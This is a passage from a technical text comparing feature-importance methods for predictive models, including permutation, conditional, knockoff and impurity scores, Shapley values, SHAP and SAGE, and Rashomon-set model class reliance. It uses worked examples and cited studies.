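Hooker and Mentch conclude that people should stop using permutation importance on flexible models with dependent features. That is sound advice for learning about the data but too strong for choosing a model. The forest's predictions change with x2 in the empty regions, and if someone moves the second thermometer, real cases will fall there. The high score for x2 is then a correct warning about this forest. Whether the score matters for choosing a model therefore depends on whether the shuffled cases could occur. Two thermometers could disagree, but pregnant men would appear only through errors in the records.

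*Please Stop Permuting Features* offers several replacements, including conditional importance, refitting importance, and a variant that shuffles the feature and then trains a new model on the shuffled data. In the ten-feature simulation, all of these ranked the features in roughly the same order for every type of model, and all gave x1 and x2 less importance when the two were correlated. The variant that trains on shuffled data makes the comparison fairer because the original and new models have the same number of features.

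The choice changed the ranking on real data too. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature ranked high under the forest's permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest, probably because the season and the time of day already help predict it. A user who kept only the top features in the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher in the second.

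All the replacements take more work. Refitting requires training another model for each feature, so a hospital with 42 measurements and five-fold cross-validation would train 210 extra models. Conditional importance avoids this but needs the distribution of each feature given all the others. That distribution is known in a simulation, but in practice the user has to build another model to estimate it and rely on that model's estimates.

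### Estimating the conditional score

One way to avoid a separate model is to use the splits a random forest has already made. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, divide the data into cells at the cutpoints a tree uses for the features correlated with xj, and shuffle xj only within each cell. They then average the resulting rise in error over all trees.

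They tested this on data with twelve features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Ordinary permutation importance greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features, partly because a tree's first split is based on each feature's individual association with the outcome. The fourth feature has a coefficient of zero, but its covariance with the outcome is 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, compared with −5 for the fifth feature, which does affect the outcome. When several features were available at each split, trees therefore often split on the fourth feature first.

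With shuffling inside cells, the first two features scored almost the same as the fifth and sixth, and the third and fourth dropped but remained too high. Strobl and colleagues count the first result as a success because those four features have coefficients of equal size. But given the other three correlated features, the first has a variance of only 0.13, so for the true equation its exact conditional importance is about 13% of the fifth feature's. Shuffling within cells removes only some of the correlation, so the score falls somewhere between permutation and conditional importance.

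In the thermometer example, suppose a tree has cut x1 only once, at 0, and the user shuffles x2 separately among the cases above and below the cut. The shuffled x2 still has a 0.57 correlation with x1, and its score in model B is 0.16, compared with 0.45 under full shuffling and 0 under exact redrawing. More cuts would bring the score closer to zero, so the score depends on how finely the trees happen to divide the data.

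Strobl and colleagues also analysed 310 short protein fragments with 104 features. Under the new score, one feature rose from 11th place to 7th, overtaking the features previously ranked 8th and 9th. They conclude that it is really more important than those two. But nobody knows the true ranking in these data, so the change shows only that the choice of score affects the ranking.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, instead convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. The new values are exact conditional draws if the features follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the conversion. The ten-feature simulation satisfies this condition, so it is a favourable test. In this simulation, the exact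 conditional importance of x1 in the true equation falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x2 rises from 0 to 0.9. The method's scores were very close to the exact values for linear models and neural networks, and varied more for forests.

Their results on the Boston housing data are more relevant to choosing a model. Of the three models they kept, a linear regression with interaction terms did best on the test data, explaining 92% of the variance against 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. In this regression, shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared loss by about 220. The variance of house values is only 84, so with that feature shuffled, the regression did far worse than a model that always predicts the mean. With the restricted shuffle, the score for the same feature was 0.72. The random forest's scores changed much less between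 the two shuffles. A forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data, so they stay within the range of those outcomes, while a regression with interactions can predict values far outside it.

Borgonovo and colleagues treat the 220 as an error, and it is one if it is meant to describe Boston's houses. It is still useful to someone choosing between the three models. The regression performs best on the test data but could fail badly in a town with an unusual combination of features, and the forest probably wouldn't fail as badly. The user can learn this only by computing both the permutation score and the conditional score. A large permutation score next to a small conditional one means that the model depends on the correlations staying as they are.

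Another approach uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that keep the correlations between them but carry no extra information about the outcome. *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (Liang, Jemielita and colleagues, 2024) tested a score computed by replacing each feature with its knockoff. It used almost the same ten-feature equation, with 1,000 datasets for each level of correlation between x1 and x2.

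As the correlation rose, permutation importance in random forests again ranked x1 and x2 too high. With a linear model, the knockoff score ranked them level with x3 up to a correlation of 0.5, then lower and lower as the correlation increased. With a forest, it ranked them too high at correlations below 0.5 and too low at correlations above that. In a second set of simulations, x1 had no effect on the outcome. Permutation importance in forests ranked it too high once the correlation reached 0.5, while the knockoff score ranked it correctly at every correlation.

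Liang and colleagues attribute the fall above 0.5 to the knockoffs. For two normal features with correlation ρ, they prove that the correlation between a feature and its knockoff is zero if ρ is at most 0.5, and 2ρ − 1 above that. At ρ = 0.9, the knockoff has a correlation of 0.8 with the feature it is supposed to replace, which they regard as a breakdown of the method.

But an exact conditional redraw of x1 has a correlation of 0.81 with the original, because both follow x2. In model A, the knockoff gives x1 a score of 0.40, close to the exact 0.38. The score falls at high correlations because x1 adds little information beyond x2, as a conditional score should. The knockoff is less accurate at moderate correlations. At ρ = 0.5, it gives x1 a score of 2, the same as plain shuffling, while the exact score is 1.5. Liang and colleagues see a breakdown because they judge the scores against the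 coefficients, which a conditional score doesn't measure.

They suggest grouping correlated features and either keeping one from each group or merging them. When they replaced x1 and x2 with their average, the scores no longer collapsed at high correlations. But after merging, the user can no longer tell model A from model B, since the two differ only in how they treat the merged features.

### Counting splits

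Impurity importance is available only for models made of decision trees. A tree divides the training cases in two at each node, for example into those with a temperature above and below 15 degrees, and picks the feature and cutpoint that make the two groups most uniform. For a numerical outcome, the impurity of a group is usually its variance. For a yes-or-no outcome it is often the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the share of "yes" cases. The importance of xj in a tree is the total reduction from all splits on xj,

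Imp(j) = Σ (nt/n) × [I(t) − (nL/nt) I(L) − (nR/nt) I(R)],

where the sum runs over the nodes t that split on xj, I is the impurity, n is the number of training cases, nt is the number at the node, and L and R are the two groups. For a forest, the user averages over the trees. A cruder version simply counts the splits on each feature.

A node with five "yes" and five "no" cases has a Gini impurity of 0.5. Suppose a split puts four of the "yes" cases in one group and the other six cases in another. The groups' impurities are 0 and 0.28, with a weighted average of 0.17, so the split adds 0.33 to its feature's importance score if this is the first node of the tree.

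The score describes one fitted model, but it records how the algorithm built that model rather than how much the predictions depend on each feature. Suppose the user trains a forest on the thermometer data. Splitting all the cases at x1 = 0 reduces the variance of Y by 0.64, and splitting them at x2 = 0 reduces it by 0.52. Forests usually choose each split from a random subset of the features. If each subset contains only one of the two, half the trees will start with x2. In each of those trees, x2 is credited with 0.52 of the total variance of 1.25, even though splitting on x1 would have reduced the variance more.

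Even a useless feature gets a positive score, because some split on it nearly always improves the fit to the training data a little by chance. Features with more possible splits have more chances to improve the fit this way. A feature with two categories can divide the cases in only one way, one with four categories in seven ways, and one with twenty categories in 524,287 ways.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) measured the consequences in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using datasets with 120 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and five features: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, none of the features was related to the outcome. Impurity importance, averaged over 1,000 runs, should therefore have been equal for all five, but it was much higher for the continuous feature and those with many categories. Counting splits produced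 a milder form of the same bias.

In the second experiment, only the two-category feature mattered. Where its effect was strongest, the outcome was "yes" for 30% of the cases in one category and 70% in the other. Even then, impurity importance failed to pick out this feature, and the feature's average score was only slightly higher than when it had been useless.

Permutation importance did better, giving the useless features scores close to zero on average. But the scores of those with many categories varied so much from run to run that one of them could easily come first by luck. The table gives the share of runs in which the informative feature had the highest permutation importance. The second type of forest chooses its splits with a statistical test that allows for the number of categories, and trains each tree on a random sample drawn without replacement.

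| Share of "yes" in the two categories | Standard forest | Forest with unbiased splits |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With the weakest signal, the standard forest's ranking was no better than picking one of the five features at random, which would succeed 20% of the time.

Sampling without replacement matters because the standard method, the bootstrap, draws some cases two or three times and omits others. This exaggerates chance patterns, especially in small categories. A larger dataset doesn't fix the problem, because the bootstrap sample grows with it.

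The same bias made the predictions worse. In the strongest version, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new cases and the unbiased forest 34%, when the lowest possible error rate was 30%. A user comparing the two on validation data would therefore pick the forest with the better feature ranking. The difference was much smaller on real RNA-editing data, where the standard forest misclassified 29% and the unbiased forest 28%.

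Strobl and colleagues note that the bias doesn't arise if all features are continuous or all have the same number of categories, as in most studies of gene activity. It matters more for hospital records that mix sex, postcode and blood pressure. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, propose a corrected impurity score that removes the bias towards features with many categories and takes almost as little time to compute as the original score.

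Software defaults still lead people to the uncorrected version. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the built-in importance scores of a random forest have long been impurity scores, and permutation importance requires a separate function. LightGBM, a popular library for boosted trees, has counted splits by default. The randomForest package in R offers permutation importance, but divides it by its standard error unless the user turns this off. Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting the size of that scaled score, because it depends on the number of trees. Two forests that rely equally on a feature can give it different scores because one has more trees.

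## What do Shapley values say about a model?

Refitting importance gave the two thermometers 0.19 and 0, although together they lower the best achievable loss by 1.00. Shapley values divide the whole 1.00 between the thermometers. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in the early 1950s as a fair way to split winnings among players who contribute unequally, and in a predictive model the features are the players.

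Let v(S) be the value of a set of features S, for example how much those features reduce the loss. The features join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in v when it joins. That change depends on which features joined earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. With p features,

φj = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain xj, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before xj. With two features there are only two orders, so

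φ1 = ½ [v(1) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(1,2) − v(2)],

where ∅ is the empty set. With the hospital's 42 measurements there are over four trillion sets, so in practice software samples some of them.

Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of all the features together, v(1, …, p) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
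- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits under the two.

This proof, which people often cite as a reason to trust Shapley values, takes v as given, so somebody still has to choose v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists nine lines of work that apply Shapley values to models in different ways and get very different results, and concludes that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

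### Filling in the missing features

A fitted model needs a value for every feature, so v(S) requires a rule for the features outside S. The two main rules both average the model's predictions over many filled-in values:

- The marginal version draws the missing features from their overall distribution and ignores the known ones: fS = E[f(xS, X−S)].
- The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known features: fS = E[f(X) | XS = xS].

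Here xS stands for the known values and X−S for the missing features. Some papers call the two versions "interventional" and "observational".

Suppose the second thermometer reads 1 and we don't have the first reading. Model A's prediction is x1, so we have to fill in a value for x1. The marginal rule averages x1 over all cases, which gives a prediction of 0. The conditional rule averages x1 over cases with x2 = 1, which gives 0.9.

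SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses fS itself as the value function. It therefore divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. If both thermometers read 1, both models predict 1, and the SHAP values are:

| | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | SHAP for x1 | SHAP for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, conditional | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
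| B, marginal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, conditional | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Users don't always know which version they have. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional rule, but their general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, approximates it with the marginal rule because that is much easier to compute. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020) point out that the original algorithm for tree models, TreeSHAP, instead estimates conditional averages from the training cases in each leaf.

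Users often average the absolute SHAP values over the cases to get one score per feature for a whole dataset. With the marginal rule, this gives 0.80 and 0 for x1 and x2 in model A, and 0.40 for each in model B. This calculation doesn't use the outcome Y. The two features tie in B because B weights them equally, even though x1 predicts Y better. A useless feature can also score highly if a badly fitted model puts a lot of weight on it.

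SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, does use the outcome. Its value function is the reduction in loss compared with having no features,

v(S) = E[L(Y, f∅)] − E[L(Y, fS)],

so the credits add up to the model's total improvement over always predicting its average.

### SAGE scores for models A and B

Without any features, both models predict 0 and have a loss of 1.25. Under the conditional rule, the other sets have these losses and values:

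| Known features | A predicts | Loss | v | B predicts | Loss | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.95x1 | 0.2525 | 0.9975 |
| x2 | 0.9x2 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.95x2 | 0.4425 | 0.8075 |
| both | x1 | 0.25 | 1 | (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

In A, x1 adds 1 if it joins first and 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 if it joins second, so its score is 0.595. x2 adds 0.81 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its score is 0.405.

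In B, x1 adds 0.9975 if it joins first and 0.1425 if it joins second, so its score is the average, 0.57. x2 adds 0.8075 if it joins first but lowers the value by 0.0475 if it joins second, because B with both readings predicts Y slightly worse than 0.95x1 does. Its score is 0.38.

x2 gets 40.5% of the credit in A, which never uses it, and 40% in B, so these scores barely distinguish the two models. A is the best possible predictor, so its conditional values are the same as if we had trained a new model on each set of features. They reflect how much information the thermometers give about Y. B's predictions are close to A's on the available data, so its scores are nearly the same.

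The marginal rule gives different values:

| Known features | A predicts | Loss | v | B predicts | Loss | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | 0.25 | 1 | x1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | x2/2 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| both | x1 | 0.25 | 1 | (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

A's scores are now 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. In B, x1 adds 0.75 or 0.30, depending on the order in which the features are added, and x2 adds 0.65 or 0.20. Their scores are the averages, 0.525 for x1 and 0.425 for x2. These scores distinguish the two models, as did permutation importance, which was 0 for x2 in A and 0.45 in B.

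It is a coincidence that B's score of 0.425 is close to the 0.45 by which its loss rises when someone moves the second thermometer. A third model, which predicts 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, has an error of (x2 − x1)/2 + e and therefore the same loss as B, 0.30 before the move and 0.75 after it. But its marginal SAGE score for x2 is −0.475. With only x2 available, this model predicts −0.5x2, which has the wrong sign and a loss of 2.40. x2 therefore contributes −1.15 if it joins first and 0.20 if it joins second. A user would be wrong to read the negative score as a sign that the model could safely lose x2. Reyero Lobo and colleagues mention a related complaint by Verdinelli and Wasserman, that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to anything tangible.

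### The case for the marginal version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations are between the things those inputs measure. To find out what an input does, we should set it to a value and leave the other inputs alone. Setting x2 to 1 inside the computer does not change x1, so x1 should keep its usual distribution, as it does under the marginal rule. The conditional rule instead uses cases where x2 happened to be 1, and in those cases x1 is different too.

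In their simplest example, x1 is a coin flip, x2 is an exact copy of it, and the model outputs x1. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to x2. They warn that researchers who tried to "improve" KernelSHAP with better conditional estimates were replacing the right quantity with the wrong one.

Their experiments add less to the argument. They scored both versions on linear models by how close each came to βj(xj − μj), where βj is the feature's coefficient and μj its mean. The marginal SHAP value for a linear model is exactly this, so the marginal version was almost certain to score better.

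Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to the obvious way of estimating a conditional average, which is to look up the training cases that match the known values. With continuous measurements, usually no other patient has exactly the same value. Whichever feature joins first then leaves only the patient in question as a match, so it gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same score, regardless of the model.

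This happened with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave credit to the other seven as well. After a tiny amount of noise was added to the data, all ten features got identical scores. Counting near matches as matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

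Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, fills in each missing feature from a single comparison case. They prove that only this method meets five conditions. One is a version of the dummy condition that refers to the model itself, so a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. For someone refused a loan, the comparison case could be an applicant of the same age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. However, somebody has to pick the comparison case, and often there is no obvious choice.

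### The case for the conditional version

Like shuffling, the marginal version has the weakness of running the model on combinations of features that hardly ever occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management because, they argued, these artificial cases can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

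Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose feature x3 is always the product x1x2. Filling in x3 independently of x1 and x2 almost always breaks this rule, so the scores depend on predictions for cases that can't exist. A supplier can exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP creates. The explanations made the classifiers look fair.

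The conditional version can also pick up indirect influence. The lender's model ignored ethnicity but approved applicants by district. Its marginal score for ethnicity is zero, but its conditional score isn't, because ethnicity carries information about the district. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, using health survey data from 25,535 people. They predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without using body mass index (BMI). The conditional version still gave BMI a nonzero score because BMI correlates with the features in the model.

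This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a user could find such proxies just by checking the correlations. A positive conditional score also doesn't show that the model treats anyone differently because of the missing feature. For example, x2, the second thermometer, gets a conditional score of 0.405 in model A, which doesn't use it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) includes a linear example in which an unused feature gets as much conditional credit as a feature that the model does use.

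The credit also depends on how many versions of a feature the user lists. Kumar and colleagues show this for an exact duplicate. Suppose the records include the second thermometer's reading in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. In model A, x1 now joins first in a third of the orders, so its conditional score is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.19 = 0.46. Each copy of the second thermometer's reading gets 0.27, so together they get 54% of the credit in a model that uses neither. The marginal scores are still 1 for x1 and 0 for each copy.

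Kumar and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values is a "catch-22" and that Shapley values are generally unsuitable as importance scores. Chen and colleagues think each version is right for some purposes. They call the marginal version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data".

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults from the records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their means. The predicted risk of default fell much more with the marginal ranking. This was bound to happen because the model was linear on the log-odds scale. Setting a feature to its mean in such a model lowers the log-odds by βj(xj − μj), which is the marginal SHAP value.

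The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise, and fitted a lasso. Ranking genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because a gene that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one could still get credit under conditional scoring.

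However, they got similar results by keeping the marginal version and replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. That took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Being "true to the data" doesn't make a score causal either, as the credit given to x2 in the thermometer data shows.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing, and adds that the conditional version requires conditional averages that are hard to estimate accurately. But for choosing between A and B, the marginal version is clearly better, because only it shows that A doesn't use x2. The conditional version isn't much use for deciding which features to drop either. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that conditional SAGE gives zero only to a feature that is independent of the outcome and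 of all the other features, and few hospital measurements meet that condition.

### An impossibility theorem

Even marginal SHAP values can be badly misleading about a single prediction. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income alone, on a scale where incomes are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and could use any of three models, f(x) = |x|, f(x) = −|x| or f(x) = 0. For an applicant with x = 0.5, the models predict 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which are also their average predictions over all applicants. The SHAP value of income is the applicant's prediction minus the average, so it is 0 in all three models. But a small rise in income would raise the applicant's score in the first model, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third.

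Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Complete: the credits add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, f1(x1) + … + fp(xp), then xj gets the credit it would get in fj alone.

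Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a popular method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the model along a straight line from a baseline case to the case being explained.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways the prediction behaves when xj moves by up to δ from its current value, such as rising or falling. The user applies some rule that turns the credits into a verdict. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of recognising the first behaviour, in the worst case over all models that show it. Its specificity is the same for the second behaviour. The theorem is that

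sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin flip achieves exactly 1, so no rule based on these credits has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem assumes that xj can take values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that some of the cases used for averaging have such values. It also assumes that the class of models includes ones that combine either behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models don't.

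The proof works like the income example. The credit depends on the average prediction, which depends on what the model does far from the applicant. So whatever the model does near the applicant, we can give the credit any value by changing the model's predictions far away.

People do read SHAP values in the way the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who studied cancer trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. In general, a value near zero doesn't justify that conclusion.

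Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the theorem is about the worst case and that training doesn't pick models to fool SHAP. The first uses a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the credit differs from the sign of the model's slope more than a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline cases is between ½ and 1.

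They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and took 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the credits could predict how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, simpler local methods, such as LIME or the slope of the model at the test case, sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to guessing, including the slope. The image results are therefore little evidence against SHAP in particular, and the evidence against it comes mainly from five small tabular datasets.

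The theorem leaves several things possible. For linear models like A and B, marginal SHAP recovers the model's behaviour exactly. For tiny changes in a feature, the slope is reliable. And for larger changes, the user can simply change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for models whose output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. To detect whether the output changes by at least ε somewhere within δ, n runs at random points give no false alarms and have a sensitivity of

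1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough for 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features the user varies together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

The theorem also concerns one prediction at a time, whereas someone choosing a model can look at many. In the income example, the average absolute SHAP value over all applicants is 0.25 for |x| and for −|x|, and 0 for the constant model. This average shows which model doesn't use income. It doesn't show which of the other two gives higher predictions for high incomes, but a plot of the predictions against income would.

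### Irrelevant features with high scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have made a different objection in a series of papers since 2023. Under their logical definition, a feature is relevant to a single prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it loses the guarantee. They constructed classifiers in which irrelevant features get SHAP credit and relevant features get none.

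A small model shows how this can happen. Let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, so that the marginal and conditional versions coincide:

| x1 | x2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the model predicts 1. The value of x1 guarantees this prediction whatever the value of x2, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant here.

The average prediction is 1.5. It is 1 if we know only that x1 = 1, and 0.5 if we know only that x2 = 1. Learning x1 first lowers the average by 0.5, and learning it second raises it by 0.5. These changes average to 0, which is the SHAP value of x1. Learning x2 first lowers the average by 1, and learning it second changes nothing, so its SHAP value is −0.5. The whole difference between the prediction and the average is therefore attributed to x2, the irrelevant feature.

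In 2024, Huang and Marques-Silva, with Olivier Létoffé, revised their explanation of the failures, tracing them to the value function rather than to Shapley's formula. They proposed other value functions that avoid the failures. One gives a set of features the value 1 if it forces the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. But checking whether a set of features forces a prediction can be very hard when the model is large.

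How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. For an applicant who wants to know why a model made one decision, a score of zero for the feature that determined it is a serious error. Someone choosing a model needs to know how it behaves in all the cases, and this model does depend on x2 whenever x1 = 0. The absolute SHAP values, averaged over the four cases, are 0.5 for x1 and 1 for x2, which correctly shows that the model uses both.

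## Can equally accurate models rely on different features?

Two models can make the same prediction for every case in the data and still rely on a feature to completely different degrees. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1, with Y = x1 + e as before, and consider the models

f = b1x1 + b2x2, where b1 + b2 = 1.

Since x1 and x2 are always equal, each of these models predicts x1 and has a loss of 0.25. Shuffling x1 changes the error to b1(x1 − x1′) + e, where x1′ is the shuffled value. The variance of this error is 2b1² + 0.25, so the permutation importance of x1 is 2b1². Likewise, the importance of x2 is 2b2².

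| Model | Loss | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 11x1 − 10x2 | 0.25 | 242 | 200 |

These models have the same loss on any number of cases like these, so the user can't use loss to choose between them. But if the second copy starts to read 1 unit too high, the loss of 11x1 − 10x2 rises by 100, while the loss of the model that uses only x1 stays the same.

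### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher and colleagues turned the idea into something a user can measure. The user picks a class of models F, a reference model fref and a margin ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is within the margin of the reference model's:

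R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(fref)] + ε}.

Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among the models in this set. The reference model could be one already in use, such as the flowchart an emergency room uses to predict how severe an injury is, even if a better model is available.

For the two thermometers, with their correlation of 0.9, we can work out the range exactly. Let F be the linear models b1x1 + b2x2, let A be the reference, and set ε to 0.05, so that B just qualifies. The loss of a linear model is

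0.25 + (1 − b1)² + b2² − 1.8(1 − b1)b2,

and shuffling x2 removes the last term, so the permutation importance of x2 is 1.8(1 − b1)b2. Since (1 − b1)² + b2² is never less than 2(1 − b1)b2, a model's loss exceeds A's by at least 0.2(1 − b1)b2. The margin allows an excess of 0.05, so (1 − b1)b2 is at most 0.25, and the importance of x2 is at most 0.45.

B reaches this limit. No linear model that predicts as well as B relies more on x2, or would lose more if someone moved the second thermometer. At the lower end, the importance of x2 is −0.02, for a model that gives x2 a small negative weight. The range for x1 is much wider, from 0.55 to 4.35. (As a ratio of losses, the range for x2 is 0.92 to 2.5.)

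More generally, if the correlation is ρ, the maximum importance of x2 in the set is ρε/(1 − ρ). Raising the correlation to 0.99 increases this maximum from 0.45 to 4.95. The model that reaches the maximum is roughly 1.58x2 − 0.58x1, which has a loss of 0.30 before anyone moves the second thermometer and 5.25 afterwards. As the correlation approaches 1, the maximum grows without bound, consistent with the result for exact copies.

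The limit is also proportional to ε, which the data don't determine. If the user sets ε to the standard error of A's loss with 25 validation cases, about 0.07, the highest importance for x2 is 0.63.

For real data, researchers have to search for the models at the two ends of the range. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for this search for linear models and for kernel models, which base predictions on the similarity between cases. They say the problem is unsolved for neural networks, because even finding the network with the lowest training loss is an open problem.

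### Inferring what a secret model uses

Researchers can use model class reliance to study a company's model that outsiders cannot inspect. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and US courts use such scores. Its formula is secret, but public records from Broward County, Florida, include the scores. Fisher and colleagues trained flexible kernel models to predict the COMPAS score itself, rather than reoffending, and computed how much the accurate models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unrecorded proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score.

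They assume that their class of models contains at least one model that predicts the scores well and relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. If so, the range must include COMPAS's reliance, even if the class doesn't contain COMPAS itself.

This assumption is weaker than assuming the form of the secret model, but nobody can check it without seeing that model. Predicting the secret scores accurately isn't enough to confirm it. Suppose the secret model is 11x1 − 10x2, where x2 is a copy of x1, and the analyst's class only allows weights between 0 and 1. Every model in the class whose weights add up to 1 reproduces the secret scores perfectly, but the importance of x1 in those models ranges from 0 to 2, while in the secret model it is 242.

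The conclusion also leaves out proxies that the records do contain. If COMPAS relies on prior arrests, and police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the analysis attributes the resulting difference in scores to prior arrests and not to race. Fisher and colleagues asked how much race and sex add to everything else in the records, which is a narrower question than whether the scores treat racial groups alike.

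### From ranges to clouds

A user can't tell from a separate range for each feature which values can occur together. The range for x1 goes down to 0.55 and the range for x2 includes 0, but no model within the margin relies little on both thermometers. If a linear model within the margin ignores x2, the importance of x1 is at least 1.55.

A variable importance cloud, which Dong and Rudin introduced in 2020, keeps this information. It has one point for each model in the Rashomon set, and the point's coordinates are the model's importance scores for all the features. For the thermometers, A would be at (2, 0), B at (0.55, 0.45), and the model 1.5x1 − 0.5x2, which has the same loss as B, at (4.35, 0.45).

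Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, plotted such clouds for models that predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. In each model, they scaled permutation importance so that the top feature scored 1. The first cloud contained only sparse decision trees, which are small trees that an algorithm has optimised as a whole. Two of the yes-or-no features came from the number of prior convictions, with cutoffs at 0 and at 3. Each feature's importance ranged from 0 in some trees to 1 in others. This is to be expected, because the two features come from the same number and can partly stand in for each other.

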